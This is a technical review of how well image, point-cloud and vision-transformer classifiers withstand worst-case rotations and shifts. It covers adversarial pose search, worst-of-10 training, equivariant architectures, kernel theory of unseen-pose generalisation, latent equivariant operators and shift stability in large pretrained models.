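Augmentation minimises only an average loss, so the natural remedy for a few bad poses is to train on them. Running the network on the full grid at every training step would multiply the training time by roughly the number of poses in the grid, so Engstrom and colleagues used a faster method, *worst-of-10 training*. At each step they drew ten random poses of each picture, ran the network on all ten, and updated the weights using only the pose with the highest loss. Training took about six times as long.

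Worst-case accuracy on the grid rose from 58.9% to 69.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 32.9% to 52.8% on ImageNet. On ImageNet, accuracy on unchanged images also regained the ten points lost to augmentation, reaching 76.1%, but a deliberately chosen pose still lowered it by 23 points. A CIFAR-10 network trained against small pixel changes, a common defence against other attacks, scored only 6.0% on the grid.

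Voting at test time helped further. The classifier labels several randomly turned and shifted copies of the input and returns the most common label. Voting raised grid accuracy from 71.2% to 81.5% on a CIFAR-10 network that had worst-of-10 training on a slightly wider range of poses. The best combination on ImageNet reached 56%. But voting lowered grid accuracy from 26.0% to 18.8% on the MNIST network without augmentation.

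Yang and colleagues added a penalty, or regulariser, that asks for the same output at both poses. For a picture $x$ with label $y$ and a transformed copy $x'$, the training loss becomes

$$\ell\big(f(x'),\, y\big) + \lambda\, D\big(f(x'),\, f(x)\big),$$

where $D$ measures how far apart the two outputs are and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. One version draws ten copies and uses the one whose output differs most from the original's. Ordinary worst-of-10 training gave 71.2% on the CIFAR-10 grid in their experiments, and this version gave 77.5%, with accuracy on unchanged pictures slipping from 91.8% to 90.4%. Adding the penalty to plain random augmentation, with no search at all, gave 73.5%. That beats worst-of-10 training without the penalty, at much lower cost.

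Gradient search is a weak test but proved useful for training. Yang and colleagues got their best CIFAR-10 result, 78.9%, by training on poses found with five gradient steps. Testing a network with the same search can overstate its accuracy. One network trained this way, without the penalty, scored 89.9% against a gradient attack but 69.7% against the grid.

In principle, the penalty need not reduce accuracy. Yang and colleagues prove that if the label does not depend on the pose within the allowed range, a model that minimises the worst-case loss also minimises the ordinary loss. If a model gives different outputs for different poses of one picture, using the best of them for every pose never increases the loss. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a family of functions that contains every invariant one. Consistent with the theorem, the penalised networks were also more accurate on unchanged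 pictures from SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. On CIFAR-10 they were usually a little less accurate.

### Did the penalty beat equivariance?

Yang and colleagues also report that their method matched or outperformed three networks "handcrafted to be equivariant to spatial transformations". G-ResNet44, from Cohen and Welling's family of networks, has equivariance to quarter-turns, mirror images and shifts built in. The Spatial Transformer Network (STN) uses a small learned module to estimate the pose and turn the picture accordingly. The Equivariant Transformer Network (ETN) also estimates the pose, but first changes coordinates so that a rotation becomes a shift, which convolution handles well.

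All the networks below trained on random rotations. The figures are percentages.

| Network | CIFAR-10, unchanged | CIFAR-10, grid | SVHN, unchanged | SVHN, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 | 89.9 | 58.3 | 94.0 | 82.6 |
| ResNet-32, penalty on random poses | 89.3 | 73.5 | 96.2 | 90.7 |
| ResNet-32, penalty on worst of 10 | 90.4 | 77.5 | 96.1 | 92.7 |
| G-ResNet44 | 93.1 | 71.6 | 95.1 | 84.9 |
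| ETN | – | – | 95.6 | 84.2 |
| STN | – | – | 95.6 | 79.3 |

None of the three networks was exactly equivariant to the transformations in the test. G-ResNet44's guarantee covers turns of 90°, 180° and 270°, but the test used angles between −30° and 30°, so 0° was the only test angle in its group. The STN's pose module is an ordinary learned network with no guarantee of equivariance. The ETN comes closer in theory, but the table shows that all three networks lost between 10 and 21 points of accuracy on the grid, where an exactly invariant classifier would lose none. The losses were far larger without random rotations in training. On SVHN, for example, the ETN scored 13.2% on the grid.

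So the experiment shows that a well-chosen penalty can beat architectures with the wrong symmetry or an approximate one. It does not compare learned invariance with an architecture whose guaranteed symmetry covers the poses under attack. Even the partly matching architecture helped, since G-ResNet44 beat the plain ResNet-32 by 13 points on the CIFAR-10 grid with the same random augmentation. The comparison also favoured the penalty, because the equivariant networks had neither the penalty nor worst-of-10 training, and because Yang and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by grid accuracy on the test set, although a wide range of values worked.

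They also tried a form of canonicalisation, in which one network estimates the pose and a second classifies the straightened picture. This scored between 83% and 84% on the CIFAR-10 grid, higher than any penalised network. But to avoid adding black edges twice, this version subtracted the estimated pose from the attacker's true pose, which a deployed system would not know, and transformed the original picture once. When the system straightened the attacked picture itself, accuracy fell to between 43% and 45%.

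### Point clouds and arbitrary rotations

Three-dimensional objects can naturally appear at any rotation, not just those within 30°. Tests usually use point clouds, which are lists of points on an object's surface like those a laser scanner produces. In *On Isometry Robustness of Deep 3D Point Cloud Models under Adversarial Attacks*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2020) attacked four classifiers on ModelNet40, a collection of computer-designed objects in 40 categories.

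The first attack uses pure rotations and needs only the classifier's answers. It divides the possible rotations into 64 cells and estimates how often poses from each cell fool the classifier. At each try it picks a promising cell, draws a random rotation from it, and updates the estimate. With up to ten tries per object, it fooled the classifiers on 95.7% to 98.3% of the objects they had classified correctly.

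The attack depended little on clever search, since a single try succeeded on 79.6% to 92.7% of objects. The four classifiers had trained only on rotations about the vertical axis, so almost any tilt was new to them. Restricting the range of rotation weakened the attack sharply. Against PointNet, it succeeded on 69.5% of objects within ±11.25° and on 5.5% within ±2.81°. When Zhao and colleagues trained PointNet on objects rotated at random about all three axes, its mean accuracy dropped to 69.5%.

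Zhao and colleagues also built an attack that starts from a rotation and then uses gradients to distort it. Within ±2.81° it still succeeded on 95.5% of objects, which they describe as success within an imperceptible rotation range, though the distortion may be perceptible. They measure distortion by the largest relative change in any squared length. This averaged 0.29 in that experiment, which corresponds to stretching some direction by about 13% or shrinking it by about 16%, and the maximum was 2.6. These transformations are not rotations, so the result is little evidence about rotation robustness, and a rotation guarantee would not cover them.

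Wang, Yang and Tao (2022), in *ART-Point*, turned the idea into a training method. Their attack starts at a random orientation and takes ten gradient steps. A small turn $\delta$ about the vertical axis $z$ moves a point from $(x, y)$ to $(x - y\delta,\; y + x\delta)$, which changes the loss through both coordinates. Write $a_i$ and $b_i$ for the rates at which the loss rises as point $i$ moves in the $x$ and $y$ directions. The slope of the loss with respect to the angle is then

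$$\sum_i (x_i b_i - y_i a_i),$$

and the other two axes work the same way. Each step turns the object by 0.01 radians about whichever axis has the steepest slope. To train a network, Wang and colleagues collected the rotations that fooled several existing classifiers, stored them by category, and retrained the network on objects turned by rotations from their own category's store.

They compared three versions of DGCNN, a classifier that links each point to its neighbours. One had random rotation augmentation. VN-DGCNN has rotation built in, because its internal features are arrows that turn with the object. ART-DGCNN had the adversarial training. The table gives accuracy on ModelNet40 in percent:

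| Network | Aligned objects | Random rotation | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGCNN, augmentation | 87.6 | 85.7 | 65.6 |
| VN-DGCNN, built-in | 90.2 | 90.2 | 90.2 |
| ART-DGCNN, adversarial training | 91.3 | 90.5 | 91.5 |

The augmented network's accuracy drops two points under random rotation and 22 under the attack, the same pattern as with images. Wang and colleagues conclude from the last row that their method is more robust than the equivariant one. But if the 91.5% in that row is worst-case accuracy, the row can't be right, because worst-case accuracy can never exceed accuracy under random rotation. In that case, the attack on ART-DGCNN must have missed failures that random rotations found.

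Sampling noise might account for a one-point excess on a test set of about 2,500 objects, but it probably doesn't explain the result for the adversarially trained PointNet++, a related classifier, which scored 87.5% on random rotations and 90.1% under attack. A more likely cause is that the attack searches too small a range of rotations. Its ten steps of 0.01 radians add up to less than 6°, so it stays close to its random starting point, and the earlier image experiments showed how easily gradient-based searches get stuck. Training may also have taught the network to associate certain orientations with certain labels, because it rotated each category's objects using that category's own list of bad rotations.

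Another measurement by Wang and colleagues, the attack's 6.6% success rate against ART-DGCNN, suggests a lower figure. If "success rate" has its usual meaning, the share of correct answers that the attack overturned, accuracy under attack was about 85%.

VN-DGCNN has the same error at every rotation, up to rounding, so its 90.2% accuracy is also its worst-case accuracy and no search is needed. ART-DGCNN's worst-case accuracy is unknown, and only an exhaustive search or a certificate could establish it. It cannot exceed the 90.5% measured on random rotations, so its advantage over VN-DGCNN is at most 0.3 points, which a few missed failures would eliminate.

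### Newer models

The image figures above come from networks that are at least seven years old, so they are best treated as historical. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) reports a comparable search on more recent image classifiers, but only over shifts. The classifiers are versions of XCiT, a vision transformer, which is a network that cuts a picture into patches and mixes information between them. The shifts wrap around, so whatever leaves one edge reappears at the opposite one. The search tried 169 shifts of each ImageNet picture, either in whole pixels up to 6 each way or in half-pixel steps up to 3 pixels each way.

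| Network | Unchanged | Worst whole-pixel shift | Worst half-pixel shift | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-Small | 82.0% | 70.9% | 71.3% | 69 hours |
| XCiT-Small, exact for whole-pixel shifts | 81.3% | 81.3% | 78.2% | 98 hours |
| XCiT-Small, alias-free | 81.8% | 81.3% | 81.1% | 487 hours |

A chosen shift of at most 6 pixels in a picture 224 pixels wide lowered a 2020s architecture's accuracy by 11 points. A smaller version of the same network lost almost 20 points, falling from 70.4% to 50.9%. The network that is exact for whole-pixel shifts lost no accuracy on them, but it lost three points on half-pixel shifts because its guarantee doesn't cover them.

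Even that three-point loss is probably an underestimate. If a network ignores whole-pixel shifts, its output depends only on the fractional part of a shift, so the 169 half-pixel shifts amount to four distinct tests: no offset, half a pixel sideways, half a pixel up, or both. Michaeli and Soudry expect larger losses under arbitrary fractions of a pixel. The alias-free network filters out the fine detail that makes sampling depend on position, and it is nearly invariant. It held up best but took seven times as long to train as the baseline.

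Rotations of objects in photographs are harder to search, because a photograph shows only one side of an object. In *AdvDreamer Unveils*, Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024) used generative models to build a 3D object from a single picture, turn, shift or resize it, and paint it back into the scene. Gradients through that pipeline are unreliable, so they used an evolutionary search that proposes poses, scores them and shifts its proposals toward those the model handles worst. On the resulting pictures, OpenCLIP and BLIP-2, two models that link images to text, lost between 65% and 80% of their recognition performance. GPT-4o, then a leading commercial model, lost nearly 50% on captioning and question answering. Some of that loss may come from the repainting rather than the pose. They tried to limit this by penalising unnatural-looking pictures during the search, but the penalty cannot entirely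 remove the effect of repainting.

Other recent measurements use fixed rotations, which give only a lower bound on the damage, since a search could find a worse rotation. *What DINO saw* (2026) tested features from DINOv2, a large pretrained vision model, on labelling every pixel of a photograph. The score, an average overlap between predicted and true regions, fell from 0.762 to 0.456 when the picture was rotated by 90°. That rotation is much larger than any in Engstrom and colleagues' range, and people would notice it at once, but it doesn't change what the picture shows.

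Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui (2026), in *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?*, compared ten point-cloud architectures across five datasets. They rotated objects by set angles and retrained the networks with a penalty, much like Yang and colleagues', that pulls together a network's internal descriptions of an object and its rotated, noisy or partly hidden copies. Afterwards, the best ordinary network and the best network with built-in invariance both scored 82.3% on a separate set of corruptions. On the rotation part of that set, built-in invariance still did slightly better, at 90.0% against 88.5%.

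With wider rotation augmentation, the ordinary networks trailed by the same margin at every angle. This is much better than the collapses of 2020, but worst-case accuracy can be poor even when accuracy barely changes with angle. If a network fails on each object at a few angles, and those angles differ between objects, its accuracy at any single angle stays high and nearly the same across angles. Someone who can choose the angle separately for each object will cause far more errors than any single angle would.

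## Can a network infer poses it has never seen from those it has?

Ordinary networks mostly cannot infer a pose they have never seen, unless it happens to resemble something in the training data. The worst-case searches on images tested poses within the range that augmentation had covered. For a pose outside that range, the network has to carry over what it learned at other poses or from other objects.

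### One digit without its upright pose

Perin and Deny's digit experiment is a clean test because the training data contain all the information needed to work out the missing pose. They made $N$ rotated copies of every digit, at multiples of $360°/N$, then removed the upright images of one class, say the 5s, and kept every pose of the other nine. They trained on 90% of the remaining images and held back 10% as the "in-test" set, which has the same mix of digits and poses as the training data. The removed upright 5s formed the "out-test" set. They repeated this with each of the ten digits as the incomplete class.

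Perin and Deny trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a small vision transformer. With eight angles, all three did about as well on the in-test set as on the training data, but considerably worse on the out-test set. Some networks start to generalise long after they have fitted their training data (an effect known as grokking), so Perin and Deny also trained for more than 1,000 passes through the data. Out-test accuracy did not improve.

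As Perin and Deny increased the number of angles from 2 to 64, out-test accuracy rose in all three architectures until the networks classified the missing pose correctly. With eight angles, the nearest 5 in the training data is tilted by 45°, but with 64 it is tilted by less than 6°, and a network that recognises a slightly tilted 5 can recognise an upright one without having learned rotation. Accuracy also rose gradually, without the jump one would expect if the networks had suddenly learned the symmetry.

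The confusion between 6 and 9 makes the test harder than it should be, because the training data still contain upside-down 6s when upright 9s are left out. But 6 and 9 are only two of the ten classes, so they can account for at most 20 percentage points of the average shortfall.

### Why the complete classes don't help

Perin and Deny explain the failure with a theory of very wide networks. As in Gerken and Kessel's ensemble theorem, the prediction at a new input depends only on the training labels and on a kernel, a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. This is called kernel regression.

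Suppose image A has label +1, image B has label −1, and $N$ rotated copies of each alternate around a ring. Suppose also that the similarity of two copies depends only on how many places apart they are in the ring. Then each row of the similarity matrix $K$ is the row above it shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of such a matrix are waves around the ring, from the constant wave to the fastest one, which changes sign at every step. Each eigenvalue is the factor by which $K$ scales the corresponding wave. Let $\lambda_N$ be the eigenvalue of the fastest wave.

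Now remove one label and let kernel regression fill it in. It picks the value that minimises $y^\top K^{-1} y$, where $y$ lists all the labels in order. This cost charges $1/\lambda$ for each wave present in the labels, so it favours patterns that the similarities support. The true labels run +1, −1, +1, −1, which is exactly the fastest wave. If the filled-in label misses the true value by $\varepsilon$, the cost is

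$$\frac{2N}{\lambda_N} - \frac{2\varepsilon}{\lambda_N} + \varepsilon^2 \,\langle \lambda^{-1}\rangle,$$

where $\langle \lambda^{-1}\rangle$ is the mean of $1/\lambda$ over all frequencies. The minimum is at

$$\varepsilon = \frac{1/\lambda_N}{\langle \lambda^{-1}\rangle}.$$

Perin and Deny call this the spectral error. If the true label is +1, the prediction is $1-\varepsilon$, so its sign is correct only when the error is below 1.

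The formula can be illustrated with two images, each in two poses, upright and upside down. The first row of the similarity matrix for these four points is $(1, a, 0.25, a)$, so the missing point has similarity 0.25 to the other pose of its own image and $a$ to each pose of the other image. The eigenvalues are $1.25+2a$, $0.75$, $1.25-2a$ and $0.75$, and the fastest wave has $\lambda_N = 1.25 - 2a$.

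| $a$ | Eigenvalues | $1/\lambda_N$ | Mean of $1/\lambda$ | Error | Prediction (truth: +1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25, 0.75, 0.25, 0.75 | 4.00 | 1.78 | 2.25 | −1.25 |
| 0.1 | 1.45, 0.75, 1.05, 0.75 | 0.95 | 1.08 | 0.88 | +0.12 |

With $a = 0.5$, the missing view of A looks more like B than like the other view of A, and the regression gives it B's sign. With $a = 0.1$, the two images are just far enough apart for the regression to get the sign right.

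The same example shows the effect of more poses. The row with $a = 0.5$ corresponds to four evenly spaced points on one circle, with similarity falling off as a Gaussian of distance. Moving B's circle away from A's until all similarities between the two images drop to a fifth of their original values gives $a = 0.1$. On these separated circles, using four poses per image instead of two reduces the error from 0.88 to 0.31. If the circles coincide, the extra poses raise the error from 2.25 to about 5.8, because the nearest neighbours of the missing point then belong to the wrong class and are even closer to it than before.

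So a network recovers a missing pose when the classes are far apart and the poses are dense. In the formula, the complete class B matters only through its similarities to A. The formula doesn't use the fact that B's copies are rotations of one another, or that the same rotation would produce A's missing copy, so the network doesn't transfer the symmetry from B to A.

Built-in invariance changes the result by changing the similarities. An invariant network treats two poses of one image as the same input, so the first row becomes $(1, a, 1, a)$ and two of the eigenvalues become zero. As they approach zero, the mean of $1/\lambda$ grows without limit and the error goes to zero, for any $a$ below 1. Perin and Deny similarly prove that a convolutional network that averages over all positions in its last layer classifies unseen shifts of an image perfectly, because its kernel is constant along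 an orbit of shifts. A network with a fully connected last layer has no such guarantee, even for shifts. Neither network has a guarantee for rotations, although the averaging network made very small errors on missing rotations of digits. Perin and Deny speculate that it detects local strokes that the rotated copies share.

Real digits don't alternate evenly around a ring as the theory assumes, so Perin and Deny averaged the similarity matrix along its diagonals to make it fit. To handle ten classes, they combined predictions for pairs of images, using 13 images per class. The formula still tracked the exact error of kernel regression across many pairs of digits, and it matched how accuracy rose with the number of angles in an ordinary trained network.

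The most serious assumption is infinite width, which keeps the similarities between inputs fixed throughout training, whereas real networks change theirs as they learn. Perin and Deny say they cannot rule out that such networks learn a symmetry in some cases. *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026) studies kernels that do adapt, on the task of adding elements of a finite group. Training sets of the same size gave very different results, and the symmetry of the training set was enough to predict which ones generalised. An adaptive kernel may therefore help, but how well it generalises depends heavily on which examples are missing.

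The ensemble theorems are consistent with this, because they apply only when the training data include every pose of every example. Perin and Deny's formula describes the same kind of infinitely wide network with one pose missing, and in that case the symmetry fails.

Networks that simulate fluids show a similar gap. *Loss Landscape Geometry of Partial Differential Equation Emulators* (2026) reports that networks trained to predict flows governed by the Navier–Stokes equations were very accurate on ordinary test flows but failed, across random seeds, when those flows were rotated by quarter-turns or reflected. The networks did become approximately equivariant to shifts. The paper traces the failure to training steps in which the gradients from rotated and reflected versions of a state did not reinforce one another, so the networks fitted the directional quirks of their data.

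### Shapes that have only turned about the vertical

The standard test for 3D objects withholds a whole family of rotations from training. Most objects in a collection of computer-designed shapes stand upright, so turning them about the vertical axis is a natural augmentation, but a robot may find the same objects lying on their sides. *Equivariant Sheaf Neural Networks* (2026) describes the three usual settings. In z/z, training and testing both rotate objects about the vertical axis only. In z/SO(3), training does the same but testing uses arbitrary rotations. In SO(3)/SO(3), both use arbitrary rotations. The z/SO(3) setting tests what a network can infer about tilts it has never seen.

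The usual dataset is ModelNet40. According to *Hierarchical Direction Perception via Atomic Dot-Product Operators for Rotation-Invariant Point Clouds Learning* (2025), it has 12,311 shapes, of which 9,843 are for training and 2,468 for testing. *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025), which credits the protocol to papers from 2018 and 2021, gives these accuracies for z/SO(3), in percent:

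| Method | PointNet | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 19.6 | 33.8 |
| Built-in equivariance (vector neurons) | 77.5 | 89.5 |
| Canonicalisation | 79.6 | 88.8 |
| Adaptive canonicalisation | 81.4 | 91.8 |

The vector-neuron version of DGCNN is the VN-DGCNN that resisted rotation attacks, and adaptive canonicalisation is the paper's own method. The ordinary networks lose most of their accuracy when the objects tilt. DGCNN scored 33.8% because its training included no tilted objects. It had the capacity to do better, since it reached 85.7% on random rotations when Wang and colleagues trained it with rotation augmentation.

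Built-in equivariance recovers much of the lost accuracy, but the result still depends on the architecture. VN-PointNet's accuracy is probably close to 77.5% at any pose.

Ordinary and invariant networks performed almost equally well in Chowdhury and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, but that doesn't contradict this table. The training penalty used rotations drawn uniformly from all rotations, so none of the networks was tested on an unseen tilt.

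A similar drop appears in networks that read engineering designs as lists of surfaces and edges. *FoV-Net* (2026) tests two such networks, UV-Net and AAGNet, on labeling each face of parts from Fusion360, a collection of designs. Randomly rotating the parts lowered accuracy by 19.2 points for UV-Net and 10.8 points for AAGNet, and the drops were larger for classifying whole parts.

The same paper also shows that invariance can reduce accuracy when objects come in a consistent pose. Adding features that depend on absolute position to FoV-Net, which is rotation-invariant, raised its accuracy on unrotated parts to 97.42% but removed its invariance. If every part in a factory's database sits the same way up, the pose carries information that an invariant network can't use. However, a network that relies on this information can fail when a part arrives in another pose.

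### Training on a wedge of orientations

In a 2026 study, Wang trained the world models on a wedge of orientations, for example 0° to 90° about one axis, then rotated a single held-out test set into each range of angles. The score is the error in the worst unseen range divided by the error in the trained range. The study is small, with one author, a laptop-scale computing budget and five random seeds for the main comparison.

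| Model | Worst unseen range ÷ trained range |
|---|---|
| Built-in equivariance | 1.00 |
| No built-in symmetry, wedge only, 2D | about 13 |
| No built-in symmetry, wedge only, 3D | about 17 |
| No built-in symmetry, augmented over all orientations | 1.06 to 1.46 |

Wang points out that the architecture guarantees equal error at every orientation, so the 1.00 mainly checks that the code has no bug. The baseline's figures are the informative ones. A similar baseline on recordings of real robot arms did 11 times worse outside its trained orientations. Wang also reports a median of 24.8, and 157 for the worst seed, on a test that combines rotations with shifts. Most of that comes from the baseline's poor handling of unfamiliar positions, so it is weak evidence about rotation.

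With a 17-fold increase, a baseline with a relative error of 0.06 in the wedge it was trained on would reach an error of 1 at some unseen orientation, which is no better than predicting that nothing will change. But Wang's baseline, which has 4.5 to 7.4 times as many weights as the equivariant model, fits its training wedge at least as well, so someone who works only inside the wedge has no reason to prefer built-in symmetry.

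The augmented baseline comes close to the equivariant model, but it isn't inferring unseen poses, because augmentation covered the whole range of orientations in training. Its remaining excess error of 6% to 46% comes from having to learn the symmetry, even on familiar poses. When the models predicted many steps ahead by feeding each prediction back in, symmetry error grew with the number of steps in the model without built-in symmetry but stayed at rounding level in the equivariant one. In a control task the gap was much narrower, at a few percent.

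Wang's guarantee covers only symmetries of the world. When several objects push against each other, turning the whole scene is a symmetry, but turning one object relative to the others is not. An equivariant model therefore has the same error for every orientation of the scene, but it still has to learn to handle new arrangements of the objects.

### What small turns can teach

Any large rotation is a sequence of small ones, so a network that handled 10° turns exactly could in principle handle a 90° turn as nine of them. If $f$ is invariant to a 10° turn $g$, then $f(x) = f(gx) = f(g^2x) = \dots = f(g^9x)$. But each equality requires invariance at a different input. An ordinary network learns invariance only near its training data, so the equalities need not hold once the rotated inputs leave the trained range.

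The chain holds better if the same few weights govern rotation for every input. Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, found an example. Attention, the operation with which a transformer lets points exchange information, scores each pair of points $x_i$ and $x_j$ by

$$x_i^\top B\, x_j,$$

up to a constant factor, where $B$ is a matrix of learned weights. Rotating the object by $R$ leaves all the scores unchanged if $R$ and $B$ commute. If the layer works on raw 3D coordinates and $B$ commutes with every small rotation, it also commutes with every product of small rotations, and those are all the rotations. It must then be a multiple of the identity matrix, and the scores are plain inner products, which depend only on lengths and angles. A constraint learned from small turns thus carries over to large ones.

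The same argument suggests why the vertical-axis test is so hard. Turns about the vertical combine only into more turns about the vertical, so $B$ can score pairs as $\alpha(x_i x_j + y_i y_j) + \beta z_i z_j$, with different weights for horizontal and vertical coordinates. Such scores stay the same when the object spins on its base but change when it tips over. Turns about two different axes are more informative, because they can combine into a turn about the third. On ModelNet40, Li and Cheng train with rotations of up to 60° about the X and Y axes and test on rotations about Z.

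Santos-Escriche and colleagues tested extrapolation on ModelNet10, the ten-category version of ModelNet. They trained three networks on small transformations and tested them on a separate range of larger ones. The networks were a small transformer (two blocks, with one attention head each), PointNet, and DeepSets, which processes every point separately and then pools the results. The transformer's invariance extended to rotations larger than any it had trained on, and its accuracy was only slightly lower than that of PointNet, which has a dedicated module that estimates a matrix to realign the object. DeepSets extrapolated poorly, and on unseen shifts it did little better than guessing.

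To check whether attention was responsible, Santos-Escriche and colleagues examined a transformer trained on 16 rotated copies of each object. Its attention scores stayed nearly the same when they rotated objects from outside the training set, as the explanation predicts. PointNet scored 19.6% in the vertical-axis test but extrapolated well here, probably because the training rotations were of a different kind, although ModelNet10 is also an easier dataset.

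These results qualify Perin and Deny's conclusion that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning a symmetry. They studied images, where a rotation changes hundreds of pixels, each with its own weights in a fully connected network. When the input is 3D points, a rotation multiplies every point by the same 3 × 3 matrix, and an ordinary transformer can represent the symmetry with very few weights. Those weights still have to be learned, and some symmetries were much easier to learn than others. Rotations combined with shifts took more augmentation than either alone, and transformations that distort angles, such as shearing, were harder still, even on poses like those in training.

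### Learning the rotation as an operation

One could try to give an image network a way to compose turns without telling it the symmetry in advance. Dinh and Deny (2026) do this with handwritten digits in *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*. They train an encoder $f$, a single linear layer that maps an image to a code of 70 numbers, together with a 70 × 70 matrix $\varphi$ that represents one 36° turn. Turning an image by $k$ steps should multiply its code by $\varphi^k$, so multiplying by $\varphi^{-k}$ should return the code of the upright image.

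During training, the program makes two copies of each digit with known turns $k_1$ and $k_2$ and computes their "undone" codes,

$$Z_1 = \varphi^{-k_1} f(x_1), \qquad Z_2 = \varphi^{-k_2} f(x_2).$$

The loss is the classification error on $Z_1$ plus the squared distance between $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, so training brings the two codes closer together. In one version, Dinh and Deny fix $\varphi$ in advance as a matrix that shifts entries cyclically. In the other, the network learns $\varphi$, with an extra penalty if 70 steps do not bring the code back to where it started.

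The training digits were turned by at most 72° in either direction, so training never used $\varphi^3$, the matrix for a 108° turn. But $\varphi^3$ is $\varphi$ applied after $\varphi^2$, so extrapolating to 108° takes only one more multiplication by $\varphi$.

At test time the angle is unknown. The program tries every candidate turn, undoes it, and compares the result with the codes of 2,000 reference digits whose turns it knows and has undone. It picks the turn that gives the closest match and passes the corresponding code to the classifier. These are the accuracies in percent, with 72° the largest angle in training:

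| Model | 0° | 72° | 108° | 144° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No operator | 77.3 | 75.1 | 31.7 | 26.1 | 25.6 |
| Fixed operator | 86.8 | 86.7 | 86.0 | 85.9 | 86.6 |
| Learned operator | 85.4 | 88.7 | 87.4 | 86.8 | 86.7 |
| Learned operator, true angle supplied | 96.1 | 96.3 | 95.8 | 95.3 | 95.7 |

Without an operator, accuracy collapses just outside the trained range, whereas a network with one keeps nearly constant accuracy and does better even inside the range. Most of the remaining error comes from guessing the wrong angle. The fixed-operator system found the right angle for only 71.5% of digits, though it still labeled many of the others correctly. With only 100 reference digits, it found the right angle 54.2% of the time and its classification accuracy fell to 76.1%.

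Operators can also combine transformations. Dinh and Deny trained a version with separate operators for horizontal and vertical shifts, using images shifted along one axis at a time. When given the shifts, it classified most combinations of the two well. With 14 positions along each axis, there are 196 combinations but only 28 single-axis shifts to learn from. This gap grows quickly with more kinds of transformation, and Perin and Deny suggest that the number of combinations is partly why vision networks are brittle in rare situations.

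The method uses more prior knowledge than it may appear to. Training uses the number of steps between views, so someone has to know how far each copy has turned. Dinh and Deny say that the 70-step period did not need tailoring to the true one. But 70 is a multiple of both true periods, 10 for rotations and 14 for shifts. A period of 64, for example, would have conflicted with both.

Extrapolation also weakened in some cases. After training on horizontal shifts of at most 4 pixels, the learned operator scored 94.2% at 2 pixels but 71.7% at 14 pixels. Supplying the true shift raised the score at 14 pixels only to 83.7%, so the operator itself had become inaccurate. A small error in $\varphi$ that compounds each time the matrix is applied would explain this. The fixed operator, which has no such error, still scored 89.6%. The learned operator barely degraded on vertical shifts.

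Dinh and Deny name several obstacles to using the method on real images. No theory predicts how far beyond the training range a learned operator stays accurate. It is also unclear what mathematical form the operator should take and where in a deep network it should go. One linear layer is enough when the transformation moves pixels within the picture plane, but an object that turns in depth reveals surfaces that the earlier picture didn't contain, and nobody knows how many layers an encoder would need for that. As of February 2026, no one had shown that latent operators extrapolate to unseen transformations on large, complex datasets.

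## Do very large training sets remove the problem?

Perin and Deny's formula suggests that very large training sets could help, because a network recovers a missing pose when enough nearby poses surround it. Billions of photographs from the web show common objects from many sides, distances and framings, so a large enough collection might close the gaps between poses. This variety would help most with turns in depth, which ordinary augmentation can't produce from a single photograph.

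Measurements since 2022 support the claim that larger training sets often make pose failures rarer but do not remove them. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) cites two earlier, stronger claims. In 2021, Radford and colleagues introduced CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images, and argued that large-scale training not tied to one task or dataset promotes more robust systems. Gunasekar wrote in 2022 that in extremely large datasets "accuracy/robustness might naturally come from dataset size itself rather than model priors".

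### A shift of one pixel

When a camera turns slightly, the scene moves across the picture, so one column of pixels leaves at one edge and a new column enters at the other. A real camera never produces the cyclic (wrap-around) shifts in Michaeli and Soudry's search. Shifman and Weiss imitated a camera by resizing ImageNet photographs to 256 × 256 pixels and moving a 224 × 224 cropping window within them. They used 1,000 photographs in which the object stays in view wherever the window goes.

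Shifman and Weiss checked whether the shift changed the label and whether it changed the network's internal representation, the list of 512 to 2,048 numbers from which the network computes the label and which other programs often use. Some change in those numbers is inevitable, so they counted the representation as changed only if the shift altered which of 1,300 pictures of the same class was most similar.

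The table shows the percentage of photographs for which each output stayed the same under every allowed shift. These figures measure worst-case stability, not worst-case accuracy, because a wrong label that never changes also counts as stable.

| Network | Accuracy | Label stable, 1 pixel | Nearest picture stable, 1 pixel | Label stable, 9 pixels | Nearest picture stable, 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
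| DINOv2 | 84.1 | 93.5 | 62.4 | 84.2 | 26.9 |
| OpenCLIP | 69.3 | 85.4 | 57.0 | 65.3 | 22.2 |
| ConvNeXt-Large | 83.5 | 94.4 | 65.6 | 85.7 | 29.1 |
| AFC | 74.9 | 97.3 | 89.8 | 87.7 | 55.0 |

DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on 2 billion image-text pairs, rely on scale to learn robustness. A one-pixel shift could change DINOv2's label for 6.5% of photographs and the nearest picture for 37.6%. A random one-pixel shift changed the label for only 2.4%, so the choice of direction matters even at this size.

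The most useful comparison is with ConvNeXt-Large, a convolutional network trained in the ordinary way on about 1.2 million labelled ImageNet photographs. It was slightly more stable than DINOv2 on every measure and almost as accurate. OpenCLIP was less stable than both, and its accuracy is not directly comparable because it comes from a nearest-neighbour classifier. The table can't isolate the effect of dataset size, because the networks also differ in design, but it shows no sign that extra data improved stability.

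AFC, an earlier alias-free network, has an output that provably does not change under cyclic shifts. That guarantee does not cover camera shifts, which bring in new pixels. A one-pixel camera shift could change AFC's nearest picture for about 10% of photographs. AFC was still far more stable than the two large pretrained networks, though much less accurate than DINOv2.

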